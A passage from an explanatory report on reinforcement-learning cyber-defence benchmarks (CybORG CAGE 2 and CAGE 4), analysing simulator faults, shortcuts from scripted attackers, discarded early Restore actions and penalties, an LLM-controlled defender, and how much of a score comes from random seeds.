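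The input still helped the agents. When the researchers hid it, mean scores against B-line fell to −30.42 for one agent and −40.6 for the other, two to three times as bad as before. It presumably helped with actions other than Remove, such as decoys that fail because the port is taken. With Remove, the fault would have deprived the agents of useful information, making it a handicap rather than a shortcut.

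### How the winner used Remove and Restore

Claypoole and colleagues (2025) studied what the winning defender's actions accomplished. They reduced each machine to a few states, based on how far red had got, and compared those states with blue's actions in recorded episodes.

Remove made up 56% of the winner's actions, but only 0.26% of its actions were Removes on a machine where Remove could work. In episodes of 100 steps, that is 56 Removes per episode, but only about one every four episodes that could evict an attacker. Between 65% and 70% of Restores were on machines where Remove would have been enough, even though Restore carries a one-point penalty and Remove has none.

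These results change the explanation of how the winner succeeded. Kiely and colleagues had counted how often each defender chose each type of action, and described the winner's approach as analyzing machines and removing red before it could escalate. They called this approach highly effective, but warned that specific behavior can't be inferred from action counts without information about the state of the network. Claypoole and colleagues added that information and found that nearly all of the Removes achieved nothing.

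Two features of the rules explain this behavior better than the faulty Remove action does. Any connection to that fault is an inference, and its false success message probably played no part, because the standard observation doesn't include it.

The first is that using Remove on a clean machine has the same effect on the network and the reward as doing nothing, so training gives an agent no reason to avoid it. According to Nyberg and Johnson, the Cardiff team also restricted its agent to a list of useful actions. If that list left out Sleep and Monitor, the agent had to fill its idle steps with something else, and could have used Remove. Kiely and colleagues also observed that the winner placed proportionally fewer decoys in longer episodes and relied more on analyzing and removing. This would fit, because once the decoys are in place, a longer episode mostly adds idle steps.

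Timing may also explain why the agent used Restore despite its score penalty. B-line escalates immediately after it breaks in, so it is already escalating by the time blue has seen the intrusion and can respond. According to the guide to the repaired code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, Remove fails in that step but Restore works. A machine that seems suitable for Remove at the start of the step may therefore need Restore. If so, the agent had learned the simulator's rules correctly, and the share of wasted Restores is smaller than it looks. This explanation depends on the guide being right about the order of moves, which Le and Stadler describe differently.

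Blue also can't see when red has broken in through a process that makes Remove fail. It may do better by taking a one-point penalty for an action that always works than by risking leaving red on a server for several steps.

Claypoole and colleagues could not reproduce the official scores, so the behavior they recorded may differ somewhat from the behavior that won the competition. They could have used a different version of the simulator or run the defender differently. The finding about Remove is so lopsided that a modest difference probably wouldn't overturn it. The share of Restores is less certain, because it depends on how quickly red escalates and how often blue detects it, and both could vary between versions.

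### The popularity of the Femitter decoy

Several leading defensive agents favored the Femitter decoy, the most obvious candidate for a shortcut. Kiely and colleagues report that the first- and fifth-place agents concentrated on Femitter. The second-place agent used many Femitter decoys against B-line but a broad mixture of decoys against Meander.

Agents would behave this way if they had learned that Femitter decoys last forever, but also if they were playing well in a simulator without the fault, because no other decoy works on Enterprise1 and Enterprise2. The number of placements is slight evidence against a shortcut, since an agent that relied on permanent decoys would need only one on each machine. But repeated attempts carry no penalty, so they may just be another way to fill idle steps.

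The agent's actions after a Restore would be more informative. In a correct simulator, a good defender should put the decoy back if red is likely to return, but in the faulty one it can skip that step. Researchers could count how often the leading agents put the Femitter decoy back after restoring Enterprise1 or Enterprise2, and compare this with agents trained on the repaired code. If agents trained with the fault skipped the step far more often, and lost points for it in the repaired simulator, that would be strong evidence that they had learned to use the fault. The published action counts don't record the order of actions, so researchers can't use them to make this comparison.

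### Which version did later papers use?

Bates and colleagues made their comparison possible by giving the full commit hash for both versions of the simulator. Later papers on CAGE 2 do not always do this. Nyberg and Johnson (2024) identify their version as commit b5a71c4 of the main CybORG repository, which is neither of the versions Bates and colleagues compared. The CybORG++ paper gives no commit.

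In *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025) describe their starting point only as CybORG's Cage Challenge 2. They add actions for patching a machine, isolating it from the network and reconnecting it, all of which human defenders have in practice. They also take out the decoys, which protects their results from the Vsftpd and Femitter faults. Remove and Restore work as they did in the original, and blue must still use one of them to evict red before reconnecting an isolated machine, because isolation leaves red's access in place. Their agents would therefore still be affected by the conditions under which Remove fails and, if the code is unrepaired, by any exploits that bring no penalty.

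If a paper does not give the version, a reader can't tell whether its scores should be compared with −54.6 or −59.3. The 4.7-point difference is larger than the spread of the top six entries in the competition.

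## Which shortcuts come from predictable attackers and fixed networks?

Fixing every bug in CAGE 2 would still leave shortcuts, because its designers chose scripted attackers and a single network. The attackers rank their exploits in a fixed order, follow scripts that every entrant could read in advance, and face the same 13 nodes in every episode. The leading entries used at least some of this predictability. It is harder to tell how much their scores depended on it, because a defender that does badly against a new attacker may simply be facing a better one.

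### The exploit ranking

When a scripted attacker breaks into a machine, it names only the target. The simulator then chooses the exploit, roughly as follows:

1. It checks which services red found when it scanned the machine.
2. From its eight exploits, it keeps those that fit these services.
3. It compares the numbers that the code assigns to these exploits. The numbers are the same in every episode.
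4. It launches the exploit that ranks first. If the service is a decoy, the exploit fails.

On User2, a Windows machine, red can attack two real services and blue can add four decoys, according to the Alan Turing Institute's tables.

| Service on User2 | Real or decoy | Exploit aimed at it | Number in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSH login | Decoy | Password guessing | 0.1 |
| Remote desktop | Real | BlueKeep | 1 |
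| File sharing | Real | EternalBlue | 2 |
| Apache web server | Decoy | Web attack over HTTP | 3 |
| Tomcat web server | Decoy | Web attack over HTTPS | 4 |
| Femitter file transfer | Decoy | Directory traversal over FTP | 7 |

Without decoys, red can only attack a real service. If blue adds a decoy that ranks ahead of every real service, red attacks the decoy first. The sources leave some doubt about whether low or high numbers rank first. The Alan Turing Institute's guide puts low numbers first, so blue should choose the SSH decoy. Under that rule, however, a decoy could outrank every real service on only two of the 11 machines that blue can protect, User2 and User3. If high numbers rank first, a decoy can outrank the real services on every machine except User1, where real services have both the lowest and the highest number. Femitter would then be the best choice for User2.

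The competition results fit better with red trying high numbers first. Femitter is the only workable decoy on Enterprise1 and Enterprise2, and it would achieve little there if red tried SSH first. But the second-place agent mostly favored Femitter against B-line, and Kiely and colleagues describe its favored decoys as highly successful.

An agent can learn this without seeing the code. Because the network never changes, the same four bits of the observation always describe Enterprise2, and both of B-line's routes pass through that machine. Placing a decoy takes one step and carries no penalty, while red usually needs at least two steps to discover that a service is fake, according to Kiely and colleagues. B-line also persists with its plan. An agent that happens to place Femitter on Enterprise2 early will score better and do it again. This strategy depends on a number in a file, and an attacker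 with different preferences would not fall for the decoy so reliably.

Developers can also build this knowledge into the defender or the simulator, as with Cardiff's decoy rule and MiniCAGE's automatic choice of decoy. Both presumably follow this ranking, so the agent benefits from it without learning it.

In the episodes that Claypoole and colleagues recorded, decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given red privileged access directly. Remove can't undo these break-ins, so blocking them saves blue a Restore or a long stretch of penalties. The artifact is that the attacker's preferences never change, not that the blocking rate is high, since decoys can work in real networks too.

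Claypoole and colleagues also found that 40–45% of the attackers' privilege escalations targeted machines where red already had the privileges that escalation would give. Some exploits give red full control immediately, and the scripts probably escalate anyway. Each of these redundant steps gains red nothing and gives blue more time to respond. This raises the score of any competent defender, including one that has learned nothing about red's habits.

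### Recognizing the attacker

Four of the top five entries in CAGE 2, including the winner, used a selector to identify which scripted attacker they were facing, then switched to a specialist policy trained for that attacker to choose blue's actions. Kiely and colleagues call these entries hierarchical.

Team Mindrake's winning defender in the first challenge had the same design. The team's repository, the Alan Turing Institute's *mindrake*, describes a selector that uses the current observation to pick "the best 'agent for the job'". Foley, Highnam and their two co-authors report that this defender lost fewer than nine points on average against either attacker at every episode length.

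The two active scripts are easy to tell apart. B-line scans one user machine and then breaks into it. Meander prioritizes scanning over breaking in, according to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, so it scans the other user machines first. A defender can therefore often identify the attacker by the second or third alert. False alarms from ordinary users could have made this harder, but *The Art of Digital Deception* (Meijer, 2024) notes that the official evaluation ran without the green agent, which simulates those users. The green agent's absence would also help explain why almost every entry scored a perfect 0 against the attacker that does nothing.

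Kiely and colleagues explain that a policy trained against one attacker does poorly against others, while a policy trained against all of them does worse against each than a specialist. Over 100 steps, the best entry with a single policy lost about 19.6 points to B-line and 18.7 to Meander, compared with 13.8 and 16.6 for the winner. These entries differed in other ways too, so recognizing the attacker may not account for the whole gap. Recognition also didn't guarantee success, since another hierarchical entry lost about 58 points to Meander.

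Recognizing an opponent is a legitimate skill, and human defenders study how particular groups of attackers behave. It becomes a shortcut when the score depends on a short, known list of opponents. A selector with two specialists must still use one of them when an attacker resembles neither script, and both may respond badly. Opponent recognition is still in use. *PPO-Based Cyber Defense Agent Training with Adaptive Decoy Deployment* (Zhong, Gao and Kunz, 2025) describes a CybORG defender that uses "adversary recognition" to adjust its decoys to targeted or exploratory attacks.

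### Unfamiliar networks and attackers

Wolk and colleagues tested their own CAGE 2 defenders under conditions that were absent from training. The defenders all used variants of PPO and included the ensemble that came second in the competition. All of them did worse on changed networks, by an amount that depended on the type of change. They also did worse against a new attacker, even though its strategy was less efficient than the ones they had trained against.

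The second result is good evidence that the defenders relied on patterns in the scripted attackers' behavior. If the defenders had learned to protect the network in general, a less efficient attacker should have been easier to stop. The result does not show which patterns they relied on, but these could include the order of scans, the route or the choice of exploits.

Meijer trained an attacker for two million steps to beat one fixed CAGE 2 defender, which had learned against the scripted attackers. Meijer then scored the defender over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps against each opponent.

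| Attacker | Mean score of the defender | Episodes in which red gained administrator rights on the Operational Server | Episodes in which red disrupted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meander | −27.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| B-line | −23.4 | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Trained attacker | −119.3 | 99.7% | 40.6% |

The Operational Server looked almost perfectly safe against the scripted attackers, but the trained attacker took it over in nearly every episode. In most of those episodes, only a timely Restore prevented the disruption.

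This shows that the defender had serious weaknesses that its scores against the scripts did not reveal, but not that scripted training caused them. An attacker trained against a single defender will find whatever weakness that defender has, and Meijer tested only one. That defender also did worse than the competition winner against both scripts, so the winner might have done better against a trained attacker, or worse if its specialists depended more on the scripts.

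In *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, McDonald (2023) trained 100 generations of attackers and defenders on a smaller CybORG network, each against a growing pool of earlier opponents, in episodes of only 12 steps. The best defender lost an average of 5.39 points to the most damaging attacker in the pool. McDonald then trained four new attackers against that defender alone. The best of them took 5.36 points, so this targeted training exposed no larger weakness than the pool already had.

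One score in the same experiment is misleading. The first defender trained against an attacker that acted at random, and lost only 0.02 points per episode in a game where an attacker that meets no countermeasures can score 56.20. The defender had learned never to use Restore, because the random attacker hardly ever managed to break in.

McDonald's analysis also suggests why a fixed opponent teaches bad habits. Suppose red has just broken into the Operational Server:

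- If red always escalates next, blue does best by restoring the server at once, which wastes red's step.
- If blue always restores at once, red does better to break in again each time and make blue pay for another Restore.
- If red always breaks in again, blue should stop restoring so readily, and then red does better to escalate.

No fixed choice is safe for either side, so the later generations learned to vary their actions at such moments. B-line always escalates immediately after breaking in, so a defender trained against it gains nothing by varying its response.

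### A harsher attacker in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 is less predictable than CAGE 2. The number of machines changes from episode to episode, and the attacker chooses its targets and actions partly by chance. When it acts on a machine it has scanned, it checks for decoys a quarter of the time, according to the probabilities that Rice and colleagues list. However, the official evaluation uses only one attacker, whose probabilities never change, so a defender can still adapt to its typical behavior.

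Rice and colleagues specified a second attacker, Wrecker, by hand to see how much the score depends on those probabilities. It has the same actions as the standard attacker but reaches the damaging ones faster. The table shows the main changes, for machines in a subnet that red has not yet searched.

| Red's access to the machine | Action | Standard attacker | Wrecker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned only | Break in | 50% | 80% |
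| Ordinary user rights | Escalate | 50% | 90% |
| Administrator rights | Search for more machines | 50% | 5% |
| Administrator rights | Impact | 25% | 55% |
| Administrator rights | Degrade the machine's services | 25% | 40% |

The standard attacker picks its next machine at random, while Wrecker puts 64% of the weight on machines where it already has administrator rights, so it keeps returning to places where it can do damage.

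KEEP's mean score over 100 episodes was −187.32 against the standard attacker and −1,115.65 against Wrecker. H-MARL Expert's was −136.43 against the standard attacker and −842.76 against Wrecker. Both losses were about six times as large against Wrecker.

Most of the extra damage came from the choice of targets. Rice and colleagues also ran KEEP against intermediate attackers. KEEP scored −316.62 against one that had Wrecker's faster progress but still picked machines at random. Adding a preference for machines red already controlled lowered the score to −539.17 at a weight of 16%, −773.08 at 32% and −928.16 at 48%. Faster progress alone accounts for about 129 of the 928 points between KEEP's scores against the standard attacker and Wrecker, and the preference for captured machines accounts for the other 799. A standard CAGE 4 score therefore depends heavily on an attacker that often ignores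 its most valuable positions.

### Reliance on the old attacker, or a harder new one?

KEEP's fall does not by itself show that it had learned a shortcut. A defender with no bad habits would also lose more points to an attacker that does more damage. To separate the two explanations, researchers need a third score, from a comparable defender trained against the new attacker. The drop then splits into two parts:

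- Extra difficulty: the old defender's score against the old attacker, minus the new defender's score against the new attacker.
- Poor preparation: the new defender's score against the new attacker, minus the old defender's score against the new attacker.

Rice and colleagues continued KEEP's training against Wrecker in three separate runs and compared the results with the released version. The average gains were 72.4, 109.3 and 25.5 points, or about 69 overall. On these figures, poor preparation accounts for roughly 69 of the 928 points, and extra difficulty accounts for the other 859.

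That split probably understates the effect of preparation. The runs started from a policy already trained against the standard attacker, and more training might not undo what that policy had learned. A defender trained against Wrecker from the beginning could do much better. Judging by the published comparisons, a hand-written defender with perfect knowledge of red's position scores about −275 against Wrecker. Ordinary defenders lack that knowledge and can't realistically be expected to match that score, but it shows that good decisions could prevent most of the damage.

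Wolk and colleagues' defenders lost points against a less efficient attacker, so extra difficulty can't explain their loss. It may explain KEEP's loss in the other challenge, where the attacker was much more damaging and further training recovered little.

### Why use scripted attackers at all?

McDonald warns that learned defenders will almost certainly come to rely on a fixed opponent's mistakes, but still calls training against such opponents "a crucial first step". Anyone testing a team of learned defenders has few alternatives, and Kiely et al. point out that developing such a team already takes substantial resources. Scripts are easy to run and inspect. Because Kiely et al. knew exactly how B-line behaves, they could explain why a narrow set of decoys worked against it.

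A scripted attacker also gives every entry the same opponent. If the organizers trained a new attacker against each entry, some would turn out stronger by luck, and the scores would be harder to compare. A fixed attacker can also rank defenders correctly even if their scores are too favorable. H-MARL Expert beat KEEP by 51 points against the standard CAGE 4 attacker and by 273 against Wrecker, so their order was the same against both attackers.

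The ranking in CAGE 2 was less stable. The winning entry came first because it was the best against Meander. It would have come sixth if only the results against B-line, summed over the three episode lengths, had counted. Every entrant faced the same test, but a different mix of attacker scripts would have produced a different winner.

Organizers could keep the public scripts for training and add attackers that entrants have not seen. They could also test the decoy shortcut directly by shuffling the numbers in the exploit ranking at the start of each episode. Red would have the same exploits and route, so its overall strength should change little. If a defender trained with the original numbers then lost many more points than one trained with shuffled numbers, the most likely reason would be that it had learned the original order.

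## What does CAGE 4 do with an action sent too early?

CAGE 4 discards the action without reporting an error, and if the action was a Restore, it still deducts a point. This fault mostly lowers scores, whereas predictable attackers tend to make them too favorable. A learning agent can't exploit the fault, but it does distort comparisons between defenders.

### How the audit worked

Most of the evidence comes from an audit of CAGE 4 that Rice and colleagues published in November 2026. They wanted to measure how much a human supervisor could add to a learned defender, so they needed to know, at every step, which action each agent was told to take (the "directive") and which action the simulator carried out. The official evaluation script saves the executed actions, the observations and each episode's total score, but not the directives or the reward at each step, so the researchers wrote their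 own recorder.

The researchers ran KEEP and H-MARL Expert in separate containers, which are packaged copies of the software with every version fixed, because the two defenders depend on incompatible software. Nearly every experiment used the same 100 seeds, the numbers that fix the simulator's random choices, and one 500-step episode per seed. Because two versions of a defender started from the same 100 situations, the researchers could subtract one score from the other episode by episode. They give a 95% interval for the average difference, which shows how much it might have changed with a different sample of episodes.

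### What happens to the action

Restore, the slowest blue action in CAGE 4, takes five steps. According to TTCP's documentation, agents "must wait until their action is completed" before the simulator prompts them for another. That wording suggests that the simulator leaves busy agents alone. In fact it accepts a directive for every agent at every step, and handles it roughly as follows:

1. It collects the directives. An outside program, such as the evaluation script, normally supplies those for blue.
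2. It replaces any directive that makes no sense with an "invalid action".
3. It checks whether the agent already has an action in progress. If not, the new action starts. If so, the old action continues and the new one disappears.
4. It works out the reward, then deducts one point for every Restore that the outside program supplied, whether or not the Restore started.
5. It returns an observation. A busy agent gets the status "in progress", which refers to its earlier action, and the record shows Sleep as its action for that step.

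CAGE 4 discards an early action because of one condition in the controller, the part of the code that runs each step. The controller keeps a table of actions in progress and stores a new action only if the agent has no entry there. CAGE Challenge's *SimulationController* reference page lists this table among the controller's attributes. If the agent already has an entry, the code does nothing with the new action, so it neither waits in a queue nor produces an error.

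An impossible action gets a clearer response than an early one. In the CAGE Challenge tutorial *Invalid Actions*, a blue agent tries to analyze a machine unknown to it, and the observation shows that the action was invalid and failed. An early action is valid, so it passes that check and is then silently dropped.

It is debatable whether discarding the action is a fault, since the documentation says that agents have to wait and the maintainers describe the behavior as intended. There is a stronger case that penalizing a discarded Restore is a fault. A comment in the code explains the cost as a flat penalty for the time a machine is out of service, but a Restore that never starts doesn't take a machine out of service.

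An agent could avoid the problem if it knew when it was busy. The raw observation includes this information in the action's status, which the CAGE Challenge tutorial *Taking an Action* lists as true, false, unknown or in progress. However, neural networks usually need a fixed list of numbers, and the version of the observation that TTCP documents for them leaves out the status. It covers the mission phase, the firewalls, the alerts on each machine and the messages from other agents. A developer could still make the agent wait by counting steps, since the documentation gives the length of every action, but a policy that sees only the current observation can't count them itself.

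### Five steps with a busy agent

In this invented example, a blue agent has alerts on two machines, A and B. It starts idle and sends a directive at every step without checking whether it is busy.

| Step | Directive | What the simulator does | Restore charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Restore A | Starts restoring A | −1 |
| 2 | Restore B | Discards it | −1 |
| 3 | Restore B | Discards it | −1 |
| 4 | Analyse B | Discards it | 0 |
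| 5 | Restore B | Discards it and finishes restoring A | −1 |

The agent has lost four points and restored one machine. If it sends Restore B again at step 6, the action starts normally, and by step 10 the agent has restored both machines and lost five points in total. An agent that waited would have restored both machines just as quickly and lost only two points.

The official record of the first five steps would show four Sleeps and one completed Restore, which would make the agent's behavior look sensible. The agent's own outputs would be four Restores and an Analyse, so counting them would overstate what it did. A reader would need to compare the two to see the problem.

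Rice and colleagues confirmed the penalty with a similar test. They sent four Restores to an agent that was still busy with an earlier one. Each of the four lowered the score by one point, and the executed actions did not change.

CAGE 2 could not have had this fault, because all its actions finish in one step.

### Turning off the check

KEEP and H-MARL Expert avoid the fault because their own code reads the status from the raw observation. While an agent is busy, H-MARL Expert allows only Sleep, and KEEP skips the policy and sends Monitor, which carries no penalty. The standard attacker has a similar check.

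Rice and colleagues switched off each defender's check and ran the same trained policy again.

| | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the check | −187.32 | −136.43 |
| Score without the check | −286.90 | −282.41 |
| Points lost | 99.58 | 145.98 |
| Restores sent to busy agents, per episode | 102.58 | 145.98 |

H-MARL's agents carried out the same actions with and without the check at every step of all 100 episodes, so the network was equally well defended both times. The score without the check was still more than twice as bad, entirely because of penalties for Restores that never ran.

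KEEP's executed actions changed somewhat because the policy chooses partly at random, and asking it for an action on more steps alters its later choices. Without the check, it sent 103.45 more Restores per episode in total, slightly more than the number of points it lost. The remaining difference of about four points was too small to distinguish from zero.

The researchers repeated the KEEP test with nine other attackers, including Wrecker, the harsher one they had specified by hand. The loss ranged from 82 to 155 points, and the charge accounted for at least 60% of it each time. The remaining difference was clearly above zero for only one attacker, where it was 15 points out of 97.

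These results are good evidence that agents can't use the fault as a shortcut. An early action changes nothing on the network, and an early Restore also loses the agent a point, so an agent gains nothing by sending an action early. The checks aren't a shortcut either, since they make the defenders follow the documented rule.

The simulator deducts the point for restoring a machine only when the action comes from an outside program. A defender that the simulator runs itself can restore machines without losing the point, which could raise its score. Developers could set up their tests this way, deliberately or by accident, but an agent can't discover this shortcut by trial and error.

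The missing check may still have affected the competition. KEEP finished fifth on the CAGE 4 leaderboard, about 80 points behind the winner, and its score fell by more than that in the test without the check. None of the four teams above KEEP released code, so outsiders can't tell whether their defenders had such a check.

Early Restores could affect a defender built on the documented observation differently. KEEP and H-MARL Expert trained with their checks on, so their training gave them no reason to avoid early Restores. An agent that lost reward to early Restores throughout training might learn to restore less often.

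### How much of a score is the Restore charge?

A defender loses one point for each Restore it uses, even if it always waits. KEEP sends 77.46 Restores per episode against the standard attacker, so this penalty makes up 41.4% of its total loss. H-MARL Expert sends 37.20, and the penalty makes up 27.3% of its loss.

The two defenders are 50.89 points apart, and 40.3 of those points come from the difference in their Restore charges. If both behaved the same way but Restore carried no charge, the gap would shrink to about 10.6 points. H-MARL Expert may still deserve its lead, since restoring fewer machines while keeping other losses low may be a sign of better judgment. KEEP might also behave differently if it were trained without the charge.

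Most of the gap comes from a penalty that TTCP's reward tables omit. A reader who relies on those tables would wrongly conclude that KEEP's users lose much more work or that red does much more harm. This penalty is in addition to any points that blue loses because users can't work during a Restore.

The omission from the documentation misleads people more than agents, because agents learn from the reward, which includes the penalty from the first episode. Some developers did know about the penalty. Rice and colleagues point out that the paper on H-MARL describes one for actions such as Restore.

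Against Wrecker, the penalty is only 6.6% of KEEP's loss and 4.9% of H-MARL Expert's, because Wrecker does far more damage while the penalty per Restore stays the same. The penalty therefore matters most in the official setting, where the attacker is mild and developers compare their scores.

### Training with and without the check

The check also affects what an agent learns. While a KEEP agent is busy, the training program skips it, records no decision, and adds any reward from those steps to the agent's next decision. For example, suppose an agent starts a Restore at step 1 and an Analyse at step 6. Points that blue loses from steps 2 to 5, while the machine is unavailable, count against the Analyse. The usual method in reinforcement learning would count them against the Restore.

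Without the check, every step is a separate decision with its own reward. The agent is penalized immediately for an early Restore, but it also has to learn from many decisions that had no effect.

After repairing some problems in the training program, Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch four times with the check and four times without it. They paired the runs so that both runs in a pair began with identical networks and used the same training seed, and therefore faced the same sequence of scenarios. Each update, or round of learning, used five episodes.

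The table gives the average over the four seeds. For a fair comparison, all the scores come from tests with the check switched on.

| Updates | Trained with the check | Trained without it | Advantage of training with the check, by seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2,210.5 | −997.7 | −1,654.0 to −454.4 |
| 200 | −718.2 | −863.7 | 80.9 to 212.3 |
| 300 | −538.9 | −703.7 | 62.6 to 271.3 |
| 400 | −457.8 | −707.6 | 82.1 to 460.0 |

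After 100 updates, the policy trained without the check was ahead in every pair. By 200 updates, the policy trained with the check was ahead in every pair, and it stayed ahead up to 400. A developer who stopped at 100 would have misjudged which method was better.

The policies trained without the check didn't learn to avoid the penalty. When tested without it, they sent an average of 261 Restores per episode to busy agents after 100 updates, and still sent 152 after 400. Switching the check on for the test removed the penalty, but these policies still did worse than those trained with the check, because they had also learned to defend less well.

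The experiment doesn't show which part of the change was responsible. When trained without the check, agents are penalized for early Restores, each agent records 500 decisions per episode instead of about 350, and rewards are attached to different decisions. Another experiment could keep the check but credit each reward to the action that caused it, which would separate the effect of misplaced rewards from the other effects. Rice and colleagues leave that for future work.

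The comparison also used only four seeds. Within each pair, 100 test episodes were enough to show clearly which policy was better from 200 updates onward, but more training runs would be needed to tell whether other seeds give the same result. If the check made no difference, all four pairs would still favor the same side one time in eight. The average advantage at 400 updates was about 250 points, with a 95% interval from −0.4 to 500. The reversal is therefore consistent across the four pairs, but its size is very uncertain.

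The experiment also doesn't show how well policies trained without the check would eventually perform. After 400 updates, even the better policies were about 266 points behind the released version of KEEP. The researchers continued training only policies with the check, so those without it might have caught up with more training.

### A supervisor that didn't wait

The discarded actions did more harm when they came from a supervisor, which in these experiments was a simple script that could see exactly where red was. The script told the responsible blue agent to restore a machine that red held, then left that agent alone for at least 32 steps. For the first month of the study, it sent directives even to busy agents. The researchers later changed it to send them only to idle agents.

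Against Wrecker, the simulator carried out 60.5% of the immediate directives to KEEP's agents and 35.8% of those to H-MARL Expert's. Once the script waited, it carried out about 99% for both. The average score improved by 172.7 points for KEEP and 316.3 for H-MARL Expert. Lower Restore penalties account for 11.8 and 20.9 of those points, so most of the improvement came from better defense.

A defender without a check can choose again as soon as its agent is idle, so it loses little beyond the action's penalty when it acts too early. The supervisor instead treated a discarded directive as if it had worked, and sent nothing for 32 steps while red kept the machine. It would have lost less if it had detected the failure and tried again.

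Waiting also changed a conclusion about the two defenders. With immediate directives, the supervisor recovered 48.7% of the extra points that KEEP lost to Wrecker but only 14.0% of those that H-MARL Expert lost. The researchers concluded that H-MARL's design was harder for a supervisor to direct. When the script waited, the figures rose to 67.3% and 58.7%, and their intervals overlapped. H-MARL's agents had been busy on 52.9% of steps, compared with 38.5% for KEEP's, so more of the supervisor's directives to them were lost.

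In another version of the supervisor, penalties for Restores that never ran lowered the score by 327 points. This version had no 32-step pause and repeated its directives as long as red held a machine. With KEEP against the standard attacker, it sent about 402 Restores per episode, of which about 74 ran, and the score was −520.29. When it waited for idle agents, the score was −192.84. The agents carried out identical actions in both cases, so the penalties account for the whole difference.

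### A language model that kept acting

Outside the audit, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used language models to control agents in CAGE 4 in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*. At each step, the model received a written description of the network that included the status of the agent's last action, which showed whether the agent was busy. The agents also used one bit of their eight-bit messages to tell each other when they were busy. However, the researchers left Sleep out of the list of actions because they wanted the agent to stay active. The model therefore could not choose to wait, even when the description showed that the agent was busy.

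The researchers examined one episode in which OpenAI's o3-mini controlled one agent and KEEP policies controlled the other four. They sorted the model's 499 explanations for its actions into four groups by similarity. In one group of 101, the model wrote that it was still setting up a decoy, then chose Analyse to check that the decoy worked. If the setup was still running, the simulator discarded the Analyse. The published groups don't show how many of the 101 actions were sent too early.

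These discards probably lowered the score only slightly, because Analyse has no penalty, the busy agent could not have done anything else, and this model avoided Restore. The greater risk is that the model would treat a machine as inspected when it had not been. Castro and colleagues suggest that explaining Sleep in the instructions could improve performance while actions are in progress.

The paper also tests teams made up entirely of GPT-4o-mini agents, which use a smaller model. These teams averaged −2,547 across several attackers, compared with −493 for teams that used only KEEP policies. The fault may have contributed more to that gap if the GPT-4o-mini agents often sent Restore while busy, but the paper gives no action counts for them. Each result is also based on only two episodes.

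The way the simulator records busy agents may also have affected the comparison. Castro and colleagues counted the actions of an o3-mini agent and a KEEP agent, and described KEEP's strategy as passive, partly because it often returned to Sleep. But KEEP's policy cannot choose Sleep. Rice and colleagues think the counts most likely came from the simulator's record, which shows Sleep whenever an agent is busy. If so, many of KEEP's recorded Sleep actions were steps on which it was still restoring a machine or removing an attacker.

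## How much of a score is chance?

Castro and colleagues based each of their results on two episodes. The official CAGE 4 evaluation uses 100, but chance still noticeably affects the score. KEEP's score from 100 episodes typically differs from its long-run average by about six points, which is more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the leaderboard. Training adds much more variation. When Rice and colleagues trained KEEP from scratch with three different seeds, the resulting defenders scored up to 127 points apart.

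### Where the randomness comes from

A CAGE 4 score depends on four kinds of random draw:

- The scenario: the simulator picks the number of machines in each zone and gives each machine between one and five services, according to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*. During the episode, simulated users choose their work at random, and occasionally let red in by opening a phishing email.
- The attacker: red picks its next machine and its next action partly by chance.
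- The policy's own sampling: KEEP's neural network gives each possible action a probability, and the program then draws one. The same policy can therefore respond to the same observation in different ways.
- Training: the network starts with random weights and learns from randomly drawn actions.

The first three sources of chance vary every time someone tests a defender, so running more episodes averages them out. But luck in training is fixed once training ends, so repeated tests of one set of weights can't show how a second training run would have turned out.

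A seed sets the starting point of a generator, the formula that produces a program's random numbers. A program can contain several generators, and a seed fixes only those that receive it. CybORG has its own generators for the simulated network and the scripted agents, while KEEP's action draws come from PyTorch, the software library that runs its neural network, so seeding either CybORG or PyTorch has no effect on the other.

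Two runs with the same environment seed start with the same network, but they soon diverge if the policy samples different actions. Suppose blue restores a server in one run and inspects it in the other. Red then holds different machines in the two runs, so the same random number can lead it to a different move.

### One command, two scores

The official evaluation script seeds the environment but not the policy. Rice and colleagues ran one two-episode command twice with the same environment seeds and got −196.5, then −181. After they changed KEEP's copy of the script to seed PyTorch as well, a two-episode run gave the same result, down to the last printed digit, on two computers with different processors. The difference therefore came from the missing seed rather than the hardware.

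Entrants had little reason to notice this. The submission guide from TTCP (2024) gives the evaluation commands without a seed, and its sample output shows the mean and standard deviation across episodes. TTCP's server runs the same script but sends only the mean to the leaderboard.

Leaving the policy unseeded prevents anyone from repeating the exact run behind a published score, but it doesn't favor any defender or shift its average score. Adding a seed would make the run repeatable, but only more episodes can bring the score closer to the long-run average.

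### How much comes from the policy's own draws?

To find out how much of a score is chance, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP on the same 100 environment seeds with four policy seeds, giving four scores for each starting situation. Differences among the four scores for the same starting situation must come from the policy's random draws. If the average of the four scores still differs from one starting situation to another, some situations are harder than others.

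The calculation treats each score as a sum of three parts:

score = overall average + effect of the scenario + effect of sampling

The researchers then compared the variances of the last two parts. Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and variances from independent sources add. An average of four scores still contains some sampling luck, so the researchers subtracted a quarter of the sampling variance from the variance of the averages and attributed the rest to the scenario.

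For KEEP against the standard attacker, the standard deviation from sampling was 59.39 points and the one from the scenario was 21.03. The share due to sampling is:

59.39² / (59.39² + 21.03²) = 3,527 / 3,969 = 88.9%

Nearly nine-tenths of the variation between KEEP's episodes comes from its own random draws and their consequences. The 95% interval is wide, from 71.6% to 99.8%, because a few episodes have a large influence. The standard deviation of the score across policy seeds was 36.5 points in the median episode and 335.4 in the most variable one. Without the five most variable episodes, the share from random draws falls to 72.0%.

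The attacker's luck may matter more than this result suggests, because the sampling share includes everything that follows from a different draw by blue, including red's later moves and the work that users lose. A single missed Restore can give red time to spread, and the resulting losses all count as sampling. The calculation can't separate blue's luck from the luck of a red agent that reacts to blue. A defender that made no random draws would have a sampling share of zero by this method, yet its scores could vary just as much from one episode to the next.

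H-MARL Expert shows a similar pattern, with a sampling share of 83.1% against the standard attacker. Against Wrecker, the share rises to 98.4% for KEEP and 90.7% for H-MARL Expert.

### The error in a 100-episode average

The same two standard deviations give the standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured average and the long-run average:

√(59.39² + 21.03²) / √100 = 63.0 / 10 = 6.3 points

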